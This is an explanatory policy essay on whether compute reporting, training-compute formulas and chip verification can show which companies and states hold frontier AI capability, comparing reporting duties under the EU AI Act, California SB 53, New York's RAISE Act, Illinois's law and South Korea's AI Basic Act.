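# Compute reporting and chip verification as evidence of who holds frontier AI capability

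## What would an assessor of AI power need to know, and why look at computing power?

The most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on very large amounts of computing power, or compute. Compute reporting means telling a public authority or the public how much compute a company owns, rents out or uses to build a model. Chip verification means checking where AI chips are or what work they do, either by inspection or through a signal from the chip. Both ideas developed around safety rules and export controls. They might also help show which companies and states hold frontier capability, the ability to do what only the most capable current AI models can do, and how much power over other people it gives them.

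An assessor is anyone who tries to establish who holds frontier AI capability, whether a regulator, court, researcher, journalist or auditor. Assessment is difficult because the holders of that capability are also the main source of information about it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that until late 2023, only AI companies knew the specifics of their largest training runs, and the US government typically heard of a new model after its public announcement.

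The problem persists even when a company gives an outside assessor access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, drew on extensive unpublished data. But Anthropic kept the right to redact material, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, though readers still have to rely on METR's account of evidence they cannot see.

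The access was still useful. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the risk report would have struggled to test either view. Redaction is not always so heavy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redactions mattered to their conclusions. But METR has no legal power to demand documents, so both exercises depended on the companies' consent.

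Anthropic introduces *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by conceding, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." One of the three measures it proposes is compute allocation, meaning how a company divides its chips among training, research, serving customers and other work. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks for something simpler, the amount of compute behind each leading model, which companies already know and could publish right away. Either disclosure would be an improvement, but neither would provide ground truth, meaning data reliable enough to check other claims against because it does not rest only on the word of the party being assessed.

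### The power at issue

"Concentrated power" can mean market share, wealth or political influence. Republican political theory has a more exact concept, domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere when nothing adequately controls that power. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the word to the Roman *dominatio*, the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. Domination comes in degrees, and it exists even while the power is unused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard example, a kind master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. Republicans still count the slaves as unfree, because he could start whipping them tomorrow and no law would stop him.

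The assessor needs evidence of what the holder of a powerful AI system *could* do, because a list of past abuses would miss a company that has behaved well so far.

The political theorist Frank Lovett gave the idea a measurable form. People suffer domination, Lovett argued in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. Three features set the degree:

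- Dependency is the cost of leaving. A worker who can easily find an equally good job depends little on the present employer. A hospital that has built its records and routines around one developer's model depends heavily on that developer if no comparable model is on offer.
- Imbalance of power is the gap between what one side can do to the other and what the other can do in return.
- Arbitrariness is the extent to which the power escapes constraint. For Lovett, power is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. A developer that can cut off a customer on a whim has more arbitrary power than one that must give notice and answer to a court.

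Theorists dispute the second and third of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) recounts that Lovett later dropped imbalance as a requirement, after Andreas Schmidt argued that two equally fast gunslingers, each free to shoot the other, dominate one another. If Schmidt is right, an even split of AI capability between two rivals would not by itself be reassuring. On arbitrariness, Pettit argues that rules are not enough and that the people subject to a power must share in controlling it. Lovett's version has the awkward consequence, which he accepted in 2010, that even apartheid might have ceased to be domination (while remaining oppressive) if officials had strictly followed published rules. Both agree that a powerful party does not reduce its domination by promising to restrain itself, which is important for AI companies.

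Chip data are mainly useful for assessing the imbalance. They can help show who can do what others cannot, but they contain far less information about exit costs or rules.

### From chip to use

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step. The compute behind a job is the total number of these operations it took, while a chip's performance is its speed, in FLOP per second. Training is the long process in which a computer works through vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request. A cluster is a group of chips networked so that they can work on one task.

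Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. Answering one user's request with the finished model, which is called inference, takes far less compute, but the total grows with use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, reports that for widely used systems, inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Training compute therefore accounts for only part of a large AI company's chip use.

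The arithmetic that connects machines to models is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves × seconds of training

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. In practice it would take longer, because clusters do not run at their peak throughout. The 10^20 and 10^26 figures come from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which used 10^26 operations as a compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty applies. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their combined speed.

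Six links connect the factory to the person who uses an AI system. A chip goes to a buyer, who wires it together with thousands of others into a cluster inside a data centre. The owner may use the cluster itself or rent time on it to a cloud customer. Whichever of them uses the cluster carries out a training run, which produces a model. Running that model also takes chips. Each kind of record covers only part of this chain.

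| Link | Kind of record | What an assessor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Location verification, by inspection or by a signal from the chip | Whether the chip is where its owner says it is |
| Cluster | Data-centre reports | Who has how much capacity, and where |
| Cloud customer | Customer identification, often called "know your customer" | Who is renting the chips |
| Training run | Training reports; usage verification | How much compute went into a model, and whether the chips were training at all |
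| Model | Training reports, in part | Who made the model |
| Use | Usage verification | What kind of work the chips are doing, or how much of it |

Some proposals for the first and last rows rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state.

Records of computing power can fail to show who holds frontier AI capability for two reasons. First, developers often rent their compute. Sastry and colleagues noted that in 2024 most AI developers did not own the compute they used, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market outside China. Even a perfect register of data centre owners would have credited much of the frontier capability to the companies renting out the compute instead of the developers using it. Second, a trained model is a file that can be transferred, so its holder need not have trained it or own the cluster it came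 from. None of the records in the table lists who has a copy.

### The case for watching compute

Computing power matters to an assessor because it helps determine what AI models can do. In 2018, Tim Hwang was among the first to draw attention to compute as a means of governing AI. The classic statement of the case is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They identify three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. The compute behind notable models had doubled roughly every six months for thirteen years, growing by a factor of about 350 million. Developers paid for this growth because more compute lowered models' prediction error. Under what researchers call scaling laws, the error falls as a power of training compute, so each tenfold increase cuts it by a roughly constant proportion. Whether a model will manage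 a particular task is harder to predict, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

The argument for watching compute rests on four properties that set it apart, not just on its importance. Talent matters too, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

Computing power is detectable. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon had announced. The cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, not counting networking or cooling. Facilities on that scale need permits, power connections and buildings the size of several football fields. But according to the paper, some data centres could escape notice, and finding one does not reveal which models are inside.

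Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, in the crudest case by unplugging it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because a published method can spread easily; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The authors valued excludability because it lets governments withhold compute. It matters to an assessor because a cloud provider that can cut off a customer holds the kind of power that Lovett's three features measure. Whether that power amounts to domination depends on the customer's alternatives and on the rules that bind the provider.

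Computing power is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their speed, memory and connections have published specifications. The paper goes further and states that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is the boldest of the four claims, and it combines counting chips with measuring their use. An inspector can count the chips in a data hall, but finding out how many operations they performed, and for which model, requires logs kept by the operator. The paper also notes in a footnote that measures of training compute are not yet fully standardised.

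Finally, computing power has a concentrated supply chain. One manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a few firms dominate chip design and the production of the machines that print the circuits. This may be the most useful property for an assessor trying to establish the facts, because someone other than the buyer knows roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them.

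The paper uses these properties to derive several ways to make AI development more visible: estimates from public information, mandatory reports by developers and cloud providers, an international chip registry, and workload monitoring that protects privacy. It presents these as illustrations, and its authors disagreed about which would be desirable. The paper argues that such records are feasible, but it could not show how well they work because hardly any existed in February 2024.

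### Three tests for a record

A record can fail an assessor in three separate ways, and success on one count does not make up for failure on another.

A register of data centres could omit the most important site even if every entry is accurate. The entries would not reveal the gap, so an assessor would need a second source, such as electricity use or chip sales, to find it. Holders of computing power can also be legally absent from the register if they fall below the reporting threshold or outside the jurisdiction.

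A reported figure may be untrue, so the assessor needs a way to check it without relying on whoever supplied it. One way is to check whether the figures for different links of the chain are consistent. If a company reported that it had finished a training run of 10^26 operations in a week on the cluster described earlier, at least one of those numbers would be wrong. This check can expose an impossible claim, but passing it doesn't confirm that a claim is true, because a cluster large enough for a given training run may have spent the month running models for customers instead.

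Even a complete, truthful record may not track capability. Compute is an input, and Sastry and colleagues called training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says the proxy has become steadily less reliable since legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, as developers have come to rely more on methods beyond the first, data-heavy stage of training.

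## Which laws make developers report training runs, and what do the reports contain?

Most laws that mention training compute do not require anyone to report it. By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three US states had enacted duties for developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold, but only the EU clearly entitles a regulator to the number of operations. The state laws use compute to decide which developers have to file, and the filings are about safety. A developer's filings in California show how it handles the risk of biological weapons, but not whether its largest training run was just over the threshold or fifty times larger.

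### The federal scheme of 2023

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the federal government demand information from industry. Any company developing or planning a model above the threshold had to tell the government about its training activities, its safety test results, who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how it protected them. The 10^26 figure was a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, out of concern that much smaller models of this kind could help someone design a dangerous organism. Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report.

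In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. They would then have to answer the bureau's questions, normally within 30 days. The bureau thought no more than fifteen companies would have to file. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule.

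The revoked federal order's reporting scheme would have given officials more than any state law gives them now. It covered who possessed a model's weights as well as who had trained the model. The Defense Production Act also allows federal officials to inspect a company's books, records and premises, so they could have investigated an answer they doubted. The California and New York statutes neither cover possession of weights nor grant that inspection power. The states' compute threshold does mirror the order's, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

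### The duties as they stand in December 2026

| Law | Developers covered | Filings and timing | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Compute figure required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market, plus any the Commission designates | Notification within two weeks; technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
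| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers with a model above 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report on each new model at release; safety framework; quarterly summaries on internal use; incidents within 15 days | Public website; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large developers only | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Public website; new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | No, but the office may add requirements |
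| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027, main duties from 2028) | As in California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Public website; state emergency management agency; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not in the model reports, incident reports or audits |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | Systems at or above 10^26 that also meet further criteria | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for defying a corrective order | None in published summaries |

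### What the EU can demand

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The provider may also argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

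A second duty is more useful for finding out who holds frontier capability. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, on request. The Act's annex on this documentation lists the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), training time and energy consumption. The duty also applies to models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, except some open-source models. The AI Office can therefore request the compute figure from a company that has never claimed to be near the frontier.

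The public gets much less information. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the Act does not require the list to show each model's training compute. A listing would mean that the model passed 10^25 floating-point operations or that the Commission designated it for other reasons.

The European duties also depend on whether a model is put on the market. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, they fall on companies that have trained a model above the threshold and deployed it in the EU. The Act's definition, quoted in the guide, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore keep a very capable model for its own research without having to report it to the Commission, at least until it prepares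 to sell the model.

The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only in August 2026, and models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Early evidence on the related duty to report serious incidents is discouraging. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about which incidents count. A training compute threshold is clearer than the definition of a serious incident, but developers are still the first to judge whether they have crossed it.

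### What a state filing contains

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of three very similar state laws. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

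AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model. The report must give the developer's web address and a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The required contents do not include training compute, the hardware, or where the training took place. A California State Assembly staff analysis said the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

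It is hard to tell from these documents even whether a model crossed the threshold. A developer can comply by putting the required information into a system card, the descriptive document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. Companies were writing system cards before the law existed, so a reader cannot tell from the document whether the law required it. Published safety frameworks are inconclusive for the same reason, since the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily.

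Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue finishes a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and then uses the model only in-house for six months. California would not require it to publish a report on the model during that time, because that duty begins when the company makes the model available to others. The company would have to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. An official might infer from the summary that a powerful new model existed, but the summary need not give the model's training compute. A company with $100 million in revenue would not have to send the summary. It would have to publish a basic report when it released the model, but the act's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

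The public filings begin only when a developer starts to share a capability, so they don't cover earlier in-house use, when the developer might have a capability that nobody else has. This is a serious limitation for anyone assessing who holds power.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to creating a public register of frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, so the requirement applies even before a model is released.

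The disclosure statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, so a company that goes public may then have few or no owners to name, although stock-market filings would provide some of the missing information. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statute exempts the contact details from publication but is unclear on whether the owners' names will appear.

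This will show anyone studying concentrated power which large companies accept that they have crossed 10^26, and the ownership entries could help establish who controls those companies. But it records nothing else about their compute. It also omits developers with lower revenue, and the definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a model trained by a government agency would not appear. A developer has to renew the statement when ownership of a model changes, but giving someone a copy of the weights, or a licence to run them, may not count as a change of ownership.

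New York could require developers to report more without a new law. The disclosure statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and the act separately allows the office to consider additional reporting for safety and transparency. The office could probably use those powers to require the training compute of each frontier model. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable discretion, because the rules it may write under SB 53 concern which federal incident-reporting standards can substitute for the state's.

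MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill also had a cost test, set at $100 million of compute, which legislators dropped in favor of California's definition. An accountant can check a developer's compute spending against invoices, although spending is a poor measure of capability.

**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Disclosure statements begin in January 2027. The safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which calls the three state laws together a de facto national standard.

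The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an intermediate text of the bill, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. These sensible protections go well beyond anything in California. But the auditor has to establish whether the developer met its safety and reporting duties, so an auditor may see training records without having any reason to report a compute total.

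All three states place their duties on developers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have bound companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Dropping the suppliers made California's later law simpler and easier to pass, but it also removed a second source for assessors. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so assessors could have used their records to check the developer's account.

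### South Korea's narrower duty

South Korea's law also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes this as a threshold for cumulative training compute, and a system that reaches it counts as "high-performance AI". Some English-language guides mistakenly give the figure as operations *per second*.

ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the Korean duties apply only to systems that cross the compute threshold and meet further criteria, including that they represent the state of the art. These criteria may tie the law more closely to frontier capability than a compute threshold alone would, but they require a judgement that a developer can dispute. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the high threshold as part of a deliberate effort to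 apply the law to as few companies as possible.

Developers that do qualify may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report to the ministry on how they have done so. The published summaries describe a safety report and mention no separate duty to state the training compute. The ministry will not check the reports closely at first. Yoo (2026) reported just before the law took effect that the government would allow a grace period of at least a year before investigations and fines.

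### The federal bill and the White House accord

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, would replace much of the state system. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and classifies developers above it by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test improves on the states' approach because it would cover a heavily funded laboratory that has not yet earned much from customers.

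Large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would publish their names. The registration closely follows New York's and would list owners and addresses. Neither the registration nor the reports that developers publish on new models would have to include a compute figure. The penalty for false information in a registration would be $10,000 a day.

The bill's main new requirement is that every very large developer retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, and it would have to disclose any material limit on its access in that report. With this access, the verifier could establish how much compute a company had used, if it thought the answer bore on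 catastrophic risk. The developer would still choose and hire the verifier, which is presumably why the bill makes independence from the AI industry a condition of the licence.

The bill allows the Under Secretary to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less training compute, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold.

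Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the bill's preemption clause is aimed at state frontier-safety laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If the bill became law, one of its first effects would be to stop New York from adding reporting requirements. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further step as of early September. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

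Meanwhile, the White House has turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These steps might improve the companies' own records, but none would by itself make a training compute figure public.

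### Who can check a claim to be below the line?

The state laws are based on the idea of "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied to AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has since developed the idea at length in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* starts from a dilemma about evidence, in which a government that regulates AI too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what the companies say.

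This is a reasonable way to learn about risk in a fast-moving field, but it is less useful for finding out who holds frontier capability, because verification begins only after a developer has accepted that the law applies to it. Under SB 53, each developer calculates its own training compute. One that puts its largest training run at 9 × 10^25 operations files nothing, so officials have no statement to test. The ban on false statements would not obviously help, since it concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with safety frameworks. Singer and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

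Critics also doubt that the law can check even the companies it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. An attorney general can use general investigative powers against a company suspected of breaking the law, but first needs a reason to suspect it.

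A whistleblower is the most likely source. SB 53's own protections cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but the people who know the size of a training run may well be engineers with other jobs. California's general labour law closes some of that gap. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects any employee in the state who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute.

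A company that wrongly placed itself below 10^26 operations would never have to hire an outside auditor or verifier. Illinois requires audits only of large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers only for the very largest.

The EU is better equipped to check what companies report. The Commission can request documents and information from a provider of a general-purpose model, carry out its own evaluation, and fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that seems to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as posing such risk even if its training compute falls below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A company that denies having crossed the threshold therefore has to be ready to defend that claim. The records the Commission receives will still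 usually be the company's own.

Kodama and Chen treat OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to the Californian and European rules, and it would be strange for any of them to deny it. It is harder to tell whether the rules cover developers that are little known, earn little, keep their models private or work abroad. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would fall below California's threshold. No filing could confirm or refute that judgement, because developers below the threshold do not have to declare that they are below it.

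California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

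## How is training compute counted, and can an outsider check the figure?

Developers have two standard ways to calculate a model's training compute, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips that trained it. The European Commission (2025) describes both in its guidelines on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and lets providers use either.

### Two counts of one training run

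The count from the model's design needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these the formula includes only the active parameters.

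The count from the hardware is the earlier product of chips, speed and time, with the speed that each chip achieves split into two parts:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. They lose some speed waiting for data and for one another.

By the first formula, an invented model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% utilisation and finish the training in roughly 23 days. Someone with the developer's records could do both calculations and see whether they agree. Agreement would be fairly good evidence for the compute figure, since the token count and the chip-hours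 come from different records.

An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the length of the training run would have to guess the utilisation. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 6.0 × 10^25 operations. A guess of 30% to 50% utilisation gives a range of 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 operations.

The EU requires about the same precision from the developer itself. The European Commission accepts any method whose result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 2.4 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25. Providers must still give the number to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it.

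The tolerance is reasonable because providers have to estimate the number before the main training run begins. It matters most near a threshold, since a developer that honestly estimates 8.0 × 10^24 could have used slightly more than 10^25, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Under the guidelines, providers whose estimate falls below the threshold should therefore keep monitoring their compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

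### Where outside estimates go wrong

Outsiders seldom know even how many chips a developer used and for how long. Leading developers now rarely publish parameter or token counts for their best models, so the first formula is often no easier to apply. The research group Epoch AI keeps a widely used database of AI models. Its *Estimation* explains that the group has to estimate some entries because papers and other sources often do not report them straightforwardly. In a separate analysis of why training compute has grown, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

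Utilisation can vary widely during the development of a single model. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on an AI model for legal work, applies the European hardware formula to each stage of training. The developers further trained Qwen3.5, an openly available model, on Nvidia B200 chips. Utilisation was about 85% during training on long documents. It fell to about 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, in the first stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores.

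The total was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. An outsider who knew exactly which chips were used and for how long, but assumed 30% utilisation throughout, would have calculated less than half that. Even the developers were partly estimating, because they took the utilisation figures for their large model from training a smaller one.

*Thomson* also presents the parameter formula as a cross-check, but doesn't report the formula's total for comparison with the hardware total. By that formula, a model with 17 billion active parameters would have to process roughly 2.5 trillion tokens to use the 2.5 × 10^23 operations counted for the document-reading stage. If the developers had recorded far fewer tokens, the 85% figure would be hard to believe.

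One of the European Commission's examples shows how far the two counts can diverge. Model H has one billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the parameter formula, the model would need to train on more than 100 trillion tokens to use that much compute, about three times the largest dataset in the other examples. Most likely the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or the reported hours included work that the parameter formula leaves out. Either way, an outsider with an accurate figure for chip-hours could still misjudge the training compute by a large factor.

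Peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on the number format used. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers behind the 989 trillion figure. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so an outsider who assumes the wrong format could be off by as much as a factor of two.

These errors may not cancel out across a developer's models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily disclose "or even track" the exact compute they use in training, so an assessor cannot assume that every developer has an exact figure.

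### What belongs in the total

Both formulas are easiest to apply to a single long training run, but developers of current models also use compute before, after and alongside that run. Two honest developers could report very different totals for the same work unless they follow the same rules about what to include.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest case in principle because it changes the model's weights directly, but its compute is harder to calculate. The developer first has the model generate attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then trains it on them. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the attempts it kept would miss the compute used to generate the ones it threw away.

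Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another AI model, raises a similar problem, as does distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The new model may get much of its ability from the teacher even though it took far less compute to train. Developers also abandon many versions during development, and some developers start with weights that another company trained.

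Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. For a distilled model, the developer counts the compute the teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. It can also leave out compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, to run experiments that only taught its staff something, and to test a model for dangers. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they will guide enforcement.

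California's SB 53 gives developers much less guidance on what to count. Its definition of a frontier model, as reproduced by AGORA, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data, abandoned versions or distillation. It is also unclear whether a company that makes small changes to somebody else's very large model counts as a frontier developer. The model's total seems to include the original training run, but the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use".

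New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute its own training used, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature removed that rule when it adopted California's definition.

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, advises developers to leave out compute used on abandoned versions, since the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It also advises leaving out recomputation, which means repeating a calculation to avoid storing the result in memory. If a developer joins several separately trained models and trains them further together, the total should include the compute used to train each of them. Models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, are counted separately.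 The Forum would allow simplifications that together change the total by less than 5%.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that such exclusions would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. They want the count to cover everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, dataset creation and abandoned versions. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs below $6 million, excluding the training of the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, provided the developer justifies the exemption in a form an auditor can check.

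Their other main exemption is for models and data that anyone can obtain for free, unless the same developer released them recently. This makes sense for an assessor who cares about imbalances of power, because a model that everyone can download gives nobody an advantage. But a total that leaves out such models would understate what the finished system can do. For instance, *Thomson* leaves the training of Qwen3.5 out of its total. If Qwen3.5 was trained on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the parameter formula would put its training at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the compute that *Thomson* reports.

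| Kind of compute | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Include | Include | No separate rule | Include |
| Private synthetic data | Include, with discarded examples | Silent | Silent | Include |
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Exclude if only lessons remain | Silent | Exclude abandoned versions | Include |
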